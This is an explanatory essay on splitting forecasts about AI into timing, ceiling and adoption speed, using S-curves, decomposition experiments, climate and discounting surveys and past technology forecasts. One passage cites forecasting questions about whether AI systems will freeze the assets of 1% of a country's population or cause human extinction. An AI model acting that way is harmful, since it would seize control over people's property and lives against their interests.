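# Separating disagreements about when advanced AI arrives, how far it goes and how fast it spreads

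## The three questions inside a forecast about AI

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) cover questions such as when machines will be able to do a given kind of work, how much of that work they will take over, and how this will affect jobs and economic growth. Forecasters often disagree by decades, or by a factor of ten or more. Past technologies offer parallels but no repeated trials from which to calculate a probability, so most long-range forecasts rest on judgment.

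Expert elicitation is an organised way to collect such judgments. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes it as asking specialists for carefully reasoned views on an uncertain quantity in their own field, often as a probability distribution, which is a range of values with a weight on each. Numbers are useful because people can mean very different things by the same word. When members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board gave probabilities for the word "likely", the lowest probability they would call "likely" differed between them by a factor of about ten thousand.

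*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) describes one full session. In July 2014 five health specialists met for a day to judge how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in the UK would change by 2035. Each privately wrote down a lowest and a highest plausible value, then a median (the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below), then the quartiles on either side. Starting with the extremes helps reduce overconfidence, which is common. In some studies, as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value. A facilitator then revealed the figures, the specialists argued over their reasons, and together they settled on the distribution that a "rational impartial observer" might hold after listening to them.

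They still held different beliefs when they went home. The agreed distribution is a compromise, and Morgan prefers to show the range of experts' judgments rather than combine them. That is better for studying disagreement, because a pooled curve mixes disagreement, which is the difference between forecasters' estimates, with uncertainty, which is the spread within one forecaster's own estimate.

### Three claims in one sentence

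Take the forecast "AI will do half of office work by 2040". It joins three claims.

The first claim in a forecast about AI is about timing, the date by which AI systems can do a stated set of tasks, whether or not anyone uses them to do so. For AI to be doing about half of office workers' tasks by 2040, systems able to do them must exist by then, and probably some years before. The second claim is about the ceiling, the level at which capability, or the share of work AI takes on, eventually stops rising. If some tasks stay beyond machines, or clients insist on dealing with a person, the share may stop at 30% no matter how much time passes. The third claim is about adoption speed, or how quickly firms, households and governments start using a capability once it exists. Economists also call this diffusion.

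A person who rejects the forecast may doubt when advanced AI will arrive, how far it will go or how fast it will spread, and the rejection will look the same in each case. The problem is general. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes economic forecasts about AI as unavoidably joint forecasts of capability and diffusion. Morgan warns that the more an outcome depends on individual and social behaviour, the more one should ask whether anybody has predictive expertise about it. An engineer may have some grounds for a view on timing but very few for a view on how fast insurance companies reorganise.

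Forecasters have three main ways to break down such a sentence. One is decomposition, which means splitting a forecast into parts, judging each separately and then recombining them. Morgan's example is a colleague's trip to the airport, which divides into the time to reach the car, the time to drive, and the time from the car to the gate. The 2014 health workshop's real target was the number of long-term conditions among the over-85s in 2035, which is the product of the 2012 rate, the growth in that rate and the 2035 population. Good data already existed for the 2012 rate and the population, so the specialists had to judge only the growth.

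A conditional forecast assumes that some other event has happened. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with made-up numbers about infection. Learning that someone is vaccinated halves their estimated chance of infection, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies that estimate by 3.5. Similarly, a forecaster could be asked what share of insurance clerks' work AI systems will be doing in 2040 if AI systems can do everything a clerk does by 2032. Forecasters can answer this even if they think the 2032 premise is absurd, so the question is useful to people who disagree about the premise.

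A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute. Sabien's *Double Crux* gives the example of a supporter of school dress codes who believes that they reduce distraction and soften class differences. Clear evidence that they do neither should change that person's mind or reveal a reason they hadn't stated. A double crux is a question that is a crux for both sides.

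### Two forecasters and one S-curve

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped path, slow at the beginning, fastest in the middle and slow again near the limit. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here share(t) is the fraction of office work that AI does in year t. K is the level at which the curve flattens, and it represents the ceiling. The parameter r sets the curve's steepness and represents adoption speed. The parameter t0 is the year in which the share reaches half of K, and it represents timing. The match is loosest for t0 because it depends on when AI is used, which is normally some time after the systems become able to do the work.

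In an invented example, forecaster A expects AI to end up doing 90% of office work and puts the midpoint in mid-2045 (t0 = 2045.5). Forecaster B expects it to stop at 30%, with the midpoint in 2040. Both use r = 0.2, at which the share takes about twenty years to climb from 12% to 88% of its ceiling.

| Year | A (ceiling 90%, midpoint 2045.5) | B (ceiling 30%, midpoint 2040) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.8% | 1.7% |
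| 2030 | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| 2035 | 9.8% | 8.1% |
| 2040 | 22% | 15% |
| 2050 | 64% | 26% |

A and B both answer no when asked whether AI will do half of office work by 2040, so a survey would record them as agreeing. But A expects AI to reach that share in 2046, while B expects it never will.

Early data cannot distinguish A from B because, long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1 and the formula reduces to roughly K·exp(−r·t0)·exp(r·t). The ceiling and the midpoint then enter only through the product K·exp(−r·t0). Tripling the ceiling leaves that product unchanged if the midpoint moves later by ln(3)/r years, which for r = 0.2 is 5.5 years, the distance between A's midpoint and B's. Early data can therefore establish the growth rate without resolving a threefold disagreement about the ceiling. In 2030, A and B differ by 0.3 percentage points, less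 than most surveys of AI use could detect.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) shows that fitted S-curves tend to predict poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, to after it. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) shows with a small numerical example that a fit using only points before the inflection may fail outright or return very wide errors. According to *Forecasting* (2020), fitting programs also tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow, and noisier data make this worse. An analyst who fitted a curve to the first few years of the table, with ordinary measurement error, would thus tend to side with B, whether or not B was right.

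Researchers have fitted the same kind of curve to a measure of AI capability and reached very different dates for its inflection point, where growth begins to slow. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates each model by its "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes on its own half the time. GPT-4's is 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data. METR's researchers had considered an S-curve and found that it put the inflection point far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits the same kind of curve and puts the inflection point on 6 June 2025, already in the past. The paper suggests that the underlying models had levelled off and that new reasoning abilities kept overall capability rising for a while, but it does not predict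 a plateau.

The next model released departed from the fitted curve, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among forecasts that called a plateau too early, before official projections of solar power and birth rates. The miss is evidence against the ceiling that the curve implied, but it is very little evidence about whether a higher one exists.

### How the parts depend on one another

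Splitting a forecast is simplest when the parts are independent, meaning that news about one would not change a person's beliefs about the others. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* gives the dates of the next British general election and the next lunar eclipse as an example. Timing, ceiling and adoption speed are hardly independent. Capable AI might speed its own adoption by doing some of the work that holds up a rollout, such as writing the connecting software and retraining staff. A slow rollout might delay further gains in capability by reducing the revenue that pays for the next generation of models.

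Hybrid seed corn, which spread across the United States from the 1930s, shows how tight these links can be. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to states and farming districts and reduced the differences among them to three numbers: origin, slope and ceiling, which correspond closely to timing, adoption speed and the ceiling. He defined the origin as the date when a district had planted 10% of its corn acreage with hybrids. It tracked the date when hybrids first clearly outyielded the old varieties in local trials, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

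Profit affected all three numbers. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explains that breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality and that seed producers went first where they expected the largest market, so expected adoption helped to determine when hybrids arrived. Hybrids yielded some 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, which meant more extra bushels on good land, so farmers there switched faster. Ceilings were also higher where hybrids were more profitable. By 1959 most of the Corn Belt was close to 100%, while the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had levelled off at roughly 30 to 60%. Griliches expected better hybrids to raise the ceiling, but a fixed ceiling still fitted the data well in all but the most marginal areas, so parts that depend on one another can still be worth measuring separately.

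Because the answers to the three questions depend on each other, separate forecasts are harder to combine. A forecaster who judges adoption speed on its own has averaged over early and late arrival dates, so the answer cannot simply be attached to one particular date. The remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts of how fast adoption would be if capability arrived early, at the median date or late. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* warns that such questions are appreciably harder than questions about a single quantity, and that there is essentially no research on which forms of them experts answer reliably.

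### Three tests for a split

Splitting a forecast into separate questions can show where people disagree, narrow the disagreement or make it possible to settle. A method that does one of these may not help with the others.

Swapping one number at a time between A's and B's forecasts shows which part causes their disagreement. If A adopts B's ceiling, A's figure for 2050 falls from 64% to 21%, slightly below B's 26%. If A instead adopts B's earlier midpoint, the figure rises to 79%, further from B's than before. The different ceilings therefore account for the whole gap, and the different midpoints partly offset their effect.

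Locating a disagreement does not always narrow it, that is, bring the estimates closer together. By Sabien's rule, a double crux succeeds when both people accept the same if-then statements. A and B could both accept that if the ceiling is 90%, the figure for 2050 is roughly 64%, and still believe in ceilings of 90% and 30%. Estimates can also converge without people's own views moving closer, as in the health workshop, where the specialists agreed on the view of an imaginary observer. A better sign of narrowing is that the forecasters' own later estimates, given separately, are closer together.

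Making a disagreement settleable means turning part of it into something people can soon observe. This takes careful wording. McCaslin and colleagues give "major progress in interpretability by 2030" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model) as an example of a prompt nobody could score, because people would still disagree in 2030 about what counts as major. Their own questions use thresholds. One asks, in part, whether by 2030 AI systems in some country will have frozen the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year.

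A clear question may still have little bearing on the dispute. McCaslin and colleagues score each question by its value of information, which is how much each possible answer would change a forecaster's view of the main issue, weighted by how likely that answer is. Their main issue was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and their judges were eight superforecasters, people with a measured record of highly accurate forecasting. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the one about frozen assets scored highest. The judges' answers implied that it would remove, on average, about 3.6% of their uncertainty. The figure for the best of ten widely followed AI questions from public forecasting platforms was 0.28%. Even a good near-term question may therefore resolve only a small part of a dispute about the distant future.

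The share of office work that AI does in 2030 is a clear question, but the answer would tell A and B almost nothing about who is right, since both expect nearly the same number. They would learn more by looking at the occupations that adopted AI earliest and asking whether its share there has passed 30% and is still climbing. That test would not be decisive either, because B's 30% is an average over all office work, and some occupations could exceed it. Similarly, a forecaster who had estimated the national ceiling for hybrid corn from Iowa alone would have been badly wrong about western Kansas.

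## Earlier experiments and surveys that split a judgment into parts

Decision analysts were already recommending decomposition in the 1960s, with little evidence that it improved estimates. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) found only one relevant earlier test before running their own experiment, which they reported in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*. In the earlier test, splitting the judgment gave better predictions of how long patients with Hodgkin's disease would live.

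### Guessing almanac figures in pieces

In one experiment, 151 students at the Wharton School estimated quantities whose true values were known, such as the number of packs of Polaroid colour film used in the United States in 1970. About half the students in each class, chosen at random, estimated the total directly. The others answered easier questions whose answers multiply to give the total. For the film question, these included the US population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera and the share of those cameras that were Polaroids. Each estimate was scored by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true figure divided by the smaller. If the true figure is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both score 5.

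Students who answered in parts had a significantly lower median error in nine of the experiment's 13 comparisons. They did worse in only one, where their median error was 6.0, against 5.9 for students who answered directly. Splitting helped more when students knew less about the quantity. It made almost no difference to estimates of the number of American families, which most students could guess fairly well. For US tobacco production, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, against 20% of the split answers.

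The sizes of these gains are rough, since only about 25 people per group answered each version of a question. The median error of the direct tobacco guesses, for example, was 103 in one group and 9 in another. The researchers also designed the splits themselves. When 11 students split two of the problems on their own, they did worse on both than 11 students who received ready-made splits, though chance could explain the difference.

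MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that the benefit of splitting an estimate into parts had limits. They asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, expecting a split to help only where the number was very large and people were very unsure of it. The table shows the average error ratio for each quantity and the spread of the answers, measured as the upper quartile divided by the lower. The first six quantities have seven digits or more.

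| Quantity | Error, direct | Error, split | Spread, direct | Spread, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the US, square miles | 34 | 1.7 | 200 | 2.3 |
| World wheat harvest, bushels | 46 | 6.9 | 2,000 | 7.8 |
| US car accidents a year | 93 | 1.9 | 15 | 52 |
| Men's trousers made a year | 17 | 10 | 100 | 29 |
| Athletic shoes made a year | 20 | 16 | 100 | 12 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 | 23 | 71 |
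| Bank failures in one year | 10 | 20 | 42 | 55 |
| Argentine immigrants a year | 4.9 | 47 | 10 | 140 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large quantities, although only three of those gains were statistically clear. The median improvement was about fourfold, calculated by dividing one error ratio by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as about 20-fold because they subtracted the ratios instead. Splitting made the answers worse for three of the four smaller quantities, and the estimate of Argentine immigration became almost ten times less accurate.

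Splitting the immigration question failed because its parts were no easier to judge than the whole. People typically got one part, the US population, wrong by a factor of two. The errors in the parts were also correlated, so they compounded instead of cancelling. If someone overestimates two factors by 20% each, the product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

The spread columns show that splitting the question narrowed disagreement for four of the six large quantities, very strongly for land area and wheat. It widened disagreement for three of the four small ones, and also for car accidents, where the direct answers had been fairly close together and badly wrong. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million accidents a year, when the true figure was 24.1 million. With the split version, the middle half ran from 1.2 million to 63 million. That range contains the true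 figure, but it is too wide to fit the average error of 1.9 printed for the same question, which may be a misprint. Estimates can therefore move further apart as they become more accurate, and people can agree closely because they are making the same mistake.

People who split the question into parts were also slightly less overconfident. They expected 33% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, and 9% did. Those who answered directly expected 39% to, and 11% did.

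Drawing on such findings, MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, advises forecasters to split a quantity only if they can judge the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It also recommends splitting the quantity in several ways where possible and comparing the results.

These experiments asked about facts that someone could look up, which a forecaster can't do for 2040. The closest test on real forecasts is *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, by Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum, which split yearly series such as car accidents and cigarette production into parts that respond to different causes. The number of car accidents, for example, is the distance people drive multiplied by the accidents per mile, and the distance can rise while the accident rate falls. Splitting cut the forecast error by more than half in nine series that fully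 or partly met the paper's conditions for it, and made little difference in three that did not.

The share of office work that AI will do in 2040 is uncertain enough to be a candidate for splitting into parts, but it is less clear that the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Shoppers know roughly how many pairs of shoes they buy in a year, while nobody has comparable experience of how fast firms adopt a machine that can do a clerk's whole job.

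### Listing the ways and multiplying the steps

Splitting a probability causes a different problem, because the way a question lists the possibilities changes the answer. Tversky and Koehler showed this in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and they usually give a higher probability to a more detailed description of the same event. For example, they think someone is more likely to have died of "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. Psychologists call describing an event in more detail unpacking. Unpacking the alternative to an event lowers the probability people give the event.

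The effect doesn't seem to arise only because people take the list as a hint that the named causes matter. To test this, Tversky and Koehler told participants to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was random, so it gave no hint about the answer, yet the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. The effect was weaker when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities, which is a reason to ask "in how many cases out of a hundred?"

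Relevant experience does not remove the effect. Researchers later gave a fictional case to 32 men who had planned searches for missing people. Those who first went through the ways the missing person could have left the search area thought it more likely that the person was outside it.

A forecast written as a chain of necessary steps is exposed to this effect. Suppose someone argues that AI will do half of office work by 2040 only if six things happen: the systems become capable, they become reliable, their price falls, firms reorganise around them, regulators allow it, and clients accept it. Each step looks fairly likely, so the forecaster gives each one 70%. Multiplying them gives

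0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.118, or about 12%.

The arithmetic is correct if 70% is the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Forecasters often judge each step on its own, and then the product is valid only if the steps are independent. These steps probably aren't independent, because if AI systems are very capable, they are also more likely to be reliable and cheap, and firms have more reason to reorganise.

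An invented example shows how much this matters. Say there is a two-thirds chance that the world is favourable to AI, so that each step has a 95% chance, and a one-third chance that it is unfavourable, so that each has a 20% chance. Averaged over the two worlds, every step still has a 70% chance. But the chance that all six happen is

(2/3) × 0.95⁶ + (1/3) × 0.2⁶ = 0.49.

That is four times the first answer, even though the six figures are still 70% each. If the first step happens, the world is probably favourable, so the second step's chance rises to 88%. If the second happens too, the third's rises to 93%. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the answer would be 70%. If success at one step made the others less likely, the answer could fall below 12%, even to zero. Without knowing how the steps depend on one another, a reader can learn from the six figures only that the chance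 of all six happening is no higher than 70%.

Small errors also compound along a chain when they push every step in the same direction. A forecaster who should have said 84% at each of six steps, but said 70% because of a general pessimism about new technology, ends up at 12% instead of 35%. Two people with slightly different temperaments can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of three without disagreeing sharply about any step.

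The chain also assumes that every route to the outcome passes through all six steps. If new firms built around AI displaced the old ones, nobody would need to reorganise the old ones, and the product of the six probabilities leaves out that route. Because the chain names six ways to fail and only one to succeed, unpacking may also lead forecasters to judge failure likelier than they would if asked a single question. Asking for the probability of each step conditional on the earlier ones accounts for dependence between the steps. Asking for the total probability directly as well helps check for missing routes, since a large gap between the two answers means that one of them needs another look.

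### Fixing the warming and asking about the damage

The laboratory problems had a right answer, and the people guessing had no stake in it. In climate economics, by contrast, experts held strong and conflicting views. For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus interviewed nineteen natural scientists, economists and other specialists about the economic cost of global warming. He reported that their answers varied enormously and differed just as strikingly between disciplines, especially between natural scientists and mainstream economists.

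Estimates of climate damage depend on how much the planet warms, how soon, and how much harm a given warming causes. Nordhaus fixed the first two by giving the experts three scenarios: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175 and 6°C by 2090. For each, they gave low, middle and high estimates of the share of world output that would be lost. Any differences in their answers had to come from their views about harm. Karger and colleagues later used a similar design for AI, fixing the pace of progress and asking about the economy.

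Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, reproduce the individual answers of the eighteen experts who completed this part. The group averages of the middle estimates were:

| Loss of world output | 3°C by 2090 | 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |

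The natural scientists thus expected about nine or ten times as much damage as the mainstream economists, even though everyone was considering the same warming by the same date. Keen's *climate change economics stupidity* (2019), a hostile critique of the economists, cites a 30-fold difference, but in expectations of serious disruption rather than in the size of the damage.

The survey located a large disagreement but did not reduce it. The experts were not simply all unsure, because some of their ranges did not overlap. For 3°C of warming, one respondent's low estimate was a loss of 10% of world output, and fifteen of the other seventeen gave high estimates below 10%.

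The comparison between disciplines is much weaker than the comparison between individuals. The natural scientists' averages match those of just two respondents, whose middle estimates of the damage from 3°C were 5% and 21%. Two people can't show what natural scientists in general believed, though both expected more damage from 3°C than all but one of the other sixteen respondents.

Another split, between losses of measured output and other losses, would have explained part of the gap. Some harms, such as the loss of species or human life, hardly appear in national accounts. When Roughgarden and Schneider set aside the four most extreme respondents, they found that people who expected more total damage also tended to place a larger share of it outside those accounts. Part of the dispute was therefore about what counts as damage and how to price it. Asking about the two kinds of loss separately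 would keep that question apart from predictions of what warming does to farms and coasts.

How an analyst combines such answers can hide the disagreement between them. In related work Nordhaus used a trimmed mean, which leaves out the three highest and three lowest answers. For 3°C this halves the average loss from 3.6% to 1.8%, and it excludes both natural scientists' answers. When Roughgarden and Schneider put the natural scientists' middle estimates into DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, the recommended carbon tax was about six times as high as with his original damage estimate. Keen argues that the survey's headline should have been the gap between the groups rather than the average. That is a fair point about reporting, whatever one thinks of the rest of the critique.

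Later surveys are much larger, but they do not repeat the comparison. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021), a research centre at New York University, invited 2,169 economists and received answers from 738. An earlier survey by the same institute found that economists expected larger and more immediate damage than previous estimates, according to Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed*. Economists may therefore have moved towards the views natural scientists held in 1994. These surveys questioned only economists, so they cannot show how much of the gap remains.

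Events cannot settle the disagreement soon either. The two scenarios in the table end in 2090, and a forecast that assumes 3°C of warming by then can be scored only if the warming happens. To get evidence sooner, experts could agree in advance on earlier signs, such as how much crop yields and output fall in unusually hot years, but Nordhaus's questions did not include any.

### Agreeing on a discount rate for different reasons

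A second survey showed almost the reverse pattern. Experts widely accepted a total, the social discount rate, but disagreed about how to reach it. Governments use this rate to compare future benefits with present costs. Small changes in it matter a great deal over long periods, since a $1,000 benefit arriving in a hundred years is worth about $370 today at a rate of 1%, $138 at 2% and $52 at 3%.

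Economists often build the rate from parts with a formula called the simple Ramsey Rule:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they become richer. The wealth effect, η × g, is the discount a planner applies to future gains because people are expected to be richer by then. Pure time preference, δ, is the discount a planner applies to future welfare only because it comes later. Many philosophers and some economists think δ should be zero or close to it.

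*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) asked over 200 experts to recommend a discount rate and give their views on its components, including a forecast of the real interest rate on safe assets. The average recommendation was 2.27% and the median 2%. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and over 90% accepted some rate between 1% and 3%.

This agreement is looser than it seems. The experts' own recommendations ran from 0 to 10%, so they disagreed about the total as well as the reasoning. Most were willing to accept 2%, but people usually agree more about what they could accept than about what they think is right. The range from 1% to 3% is also wide in practice, since the $1,000 benefit is worth seven times as much at one end as at the other.

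The components also did not always combine as the formula implies. Drupp and colleagues found that most experts did not follow the simple Ramsey Rule when they recommended a rate, so combining an expert's own δ, η and g would often give a different rate from the one the expert recommended. Calculation alone cannot settle which rate better represents the expert's view, so researchers have to judge. A split that follows a standard theory may not match how people reach their conclusions.

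When people agree on a total for different reasons, their agreement can break down when circumstances change. Suppose two experts both expect consumption to grow by 2% a year and both recommend a discount rate of 2%, but the first has δ = 0 and η = 1, while the second has δ = 1.5% and η = 0.25. If expected growth falls to 1%, the first expert's rate drops to 1% and the second's only to 1.75%. The first then values the $1,000 benefit at $370 and the second at about $176. Forecasters A and B also gave the same answer about 2040 for different reasons, so their agreement could break down in a similar way.

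Agreement of this kind may be enough for a government that only needs to choose a discount rate. A follow-up survey by Nesje, Freeman and colleagues asked philosophers as well as economists about discounting. The published version, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, reports that the two disciplines could support similar policies despite very different views about what the present owes the future.

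Growth and interest rates are predictions that can be checked against later data, although a long-run average takes decades to become clear. Pure time preference and, for many economists, η reflect judgments about fairness between generations, so no future event will show that an expert who chose δ = 0 was wrong. Disputes about AI can also depend on choices of definition. For example, two forecasters may disagree about whether AI has done a task if a person still signs off the result, and data on office work will not settle this until they agree on a definition.

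## Which part past technology forecasts got wrong

Many technology forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s can now be checked against what happened. People often conclude from them that forecasters are good at predicting what a technology will be able to do but bad at predicting how fast people will adopt it. Checking that conclusion requires sorting each error by whether it concerned when the technology would arrive, how far it would go or how fast it would spread, and the original forecasters seldom separated the three.

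### Experts who never met

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US military, developed the Delphi method. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The aim was to let experts exchange arguments without the pressures of a meeting, such as a persuasive speaker or reluctance to drop an opinion they have defended in public. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) reports forecasts by 82 people on six panels, looking as far as fifty years ahead.

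The science panel first listed inventions that the world needed and could achieve within fifty years, and the researchers condensed the list to 49 items. In the second round, members gave the probability that each item would happen in each of several periods. From these the researchers worked out the year by which each member thought the item had a 50% chance of happening. The answers for ten items were already close, so in the third round the researchers announced a consensus on them and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to say why. They also sent 17 of the other 39 items back to the panel and asked members far from the majority to explain their answers. In the fourth round, they shared those reasons with the panel and asked again.

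The forecasters' answers moved closer together when questions were repeated, sometimes by a lot. The median date for widespread use of drugs to change personality went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983, and the gap between the quartiles shrank from 66 years to 20. Across all the repeated questions that Gordon and Helmer compared, the final gap was typically five-eighths of the original.

Some of this narrowing came from clarification, because the researchers reworded vague questions between rounds. But a panel's estimates could narrow just as much without anyone learning anything. If every member moves three-eighths of the way towards the median, the gap shrinks to five-eighths of its original size and the median stays the same, whether or not it is right. Only people far from the majority had to defend their dates, so giving way took less effort than holding out. Gordon and Helmer described the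 feedback as a mild form of "anonymous social pressure" and conceded that they should have pressed harder for the minority's reasons. When everyone has seen where the majority stands, closer agreement in later estimates is therefore weaker evidence that people changed their minds.

The automation panel's forecasts of when a machine could score above 150 on a standard IQ test converged but became less accurate. The machine had only to answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. In the third round, the middle half of the dates ran from 1985 to 2025, with a median of 1995. In the fourth round, which used clearer wording, the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000, with a median of 1990. Computers that could answer varied test questions in ordinary English appeared only in the 2020s.

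The study's space panel put the median date for a crewed Moon landing between 1968 and 1970, and the landing came in 1969. Gordon and Helmer attributed the close agreement on near-term events to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to keep. The panel also expected a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and none of these happened. The United States had shown that it could reach the Moon and then stopped paying for the trips, so the panel's main mistake was about how far the programme would go. The automation panel expected machines to displace a quarter of the workforce from office work and services at some time between 1974 and 1979, and forecasters still argue about a version of that claim.

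The population panel came closest to separating capability from adoption. Its members agreed much more about when cheap, simple contraception would become available than about how widely people would accept it. They forecast a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000, about a billion too low. Since they also had to forecast death rates and food supply, the total alone is not enough to determine how much of the error came from their views on acceptance.

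### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to grade each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% received an average grade that counted as accurate.

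Kahn and Wiener had expected to score far higher than 45%. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list, although their wording is ambiguous. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, resolves this using a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" developments. Kahn and Wiener gave these chances of up to about 83%, so they must have given the developments on the main list higher chances still. Muehlhauser also points out that nobody polled other experts about the same items in 1967, so it is hard to say how much skill a score of 45% represents.

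The judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications as correct, but fewer than half of those in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to a sustained trend in computing, in which falling costs let more people experiment and their experiments lowered costs further. The economist John Kay makes the related point that someone who had projected past progress forward from 1966 would have expected too much in materials, transport and medicine, and too little only in electronics.

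Albright's grades do not separate timing from the other parts of a forecast. The scale has one grade for things that have not happened yet but still might, and another for forecasts that were wrong. Averaging the eight judges' grades blurs the difference. If four judges call a forecast good and four call it wrong, the average is "not yet", although no judge gave it that grade.

The individual forecasts went wrong for different reasons. Two of the four worst-rated concerned human hibernation, which nobody has learned to induce for months at a time. Another was the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. The United States had already set off test blasts of this kind, and the main obstacles were fallout and public opposition. Kay gives the example of the automated department store, which is technically feasible, but shoppers do not want it.

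### Reactors that nobody ordered

Forecasts of US nuclear power were much further off. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of US nuclear capacity by 2000. Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, put the actual figure at 99 gigawatts in May 1994, and it barely changed over the rest of the decade. The forecast was 8 to 15 times the actual capacity.

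Ten years earlier, the commission had forecast too little capacity. Its 1962 report projected 40 gigawatts by 1980, when the country had about 52. Utilities were ordering reactors faster than expected, and in looking back on 1967 the magazine Resources noted how consistently the commission had raised its long-range projection. Like the early figures for forecasters A and B, this growth gave little indication of the ceiling.

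The limit on US nuclear power's growth showed up first in reactor orders. No reactor that a US utility ordered after 1973 had been completed by 1994, and the last order came in 1978. But plants ordered earlier were still opening. GAO's *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power*, a 1979 report to Congress, credits nuclear plants with over half of the growth in US electricity output since 1972. Anyone tracking only operating reactors would have seen rapid adoption for years after demand for new ones had disappeared.

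Part of the error in the nuclear forecast came from overestimating electricity demand. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, report that the last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo put US energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules, when the actual figure was 103. A trend projection from the 1960s had about half of all energy going to generate electricity by the end of the century, but the actual share was 33%. Together, these projections imply about 100 exajoules for power stations, roughly three times the actual 34. A forecaster who used them would have overestimated nuclear power about threefold even with nuclear's share of electricity exactly right. The commission may have assumed a different demand, so the split is only approximate, but it leaves an error of roughly three to five times for nuclear power itself.

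That remaining error was mostly about the ceiling. The reactors worked, and by 1993 they supplied 21% of US electricity. But construction costs did not fall as predicted, operating costs rose, regulators tightened the rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and few communities wanted a plant nearby.

Craig and colleagues also describe a 1963 forecast by the research institute Resources for the Future that predicted US energy use in 1980 almost exactly, but only because two errors cancelled out. It expected too little growth before the oil embargoes and too much afterwards. Someone checking the forecast in 1980 would have praised the method, but its figure for 2000 was 37% too high.

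In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson forecast that the United States would use 168 exajoules of energy in 2000, assuming oil at about $25 a barrel and electricity at about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Prices in 2000 were close to those figures, but the forecast was more than 60% too high. Because Hudson and Jorgenson stated their price assumptions separately, we can trace the error to how much energy they expected the economy to use at those prices.

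### Solar panels, batteries and wind turbines

Solar forecasts have missed in the opposite direction. The International Energy Agency has repeatedly underestimated solar construction over the past 15 years, according to the Woodwell Climate Research Center (2026). *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, reviewed 40 studies of solar, wind and battery costs and found that the projections were higher than actual costs. About half of the studies projected that a large solar plant would cost more in 2050 than buyers were already paying in 2023, roughly $500 per kilowatt, according to the trade publication pv magazine. Similarly, a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks pointed to battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but packs reached that price in 2024, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*.

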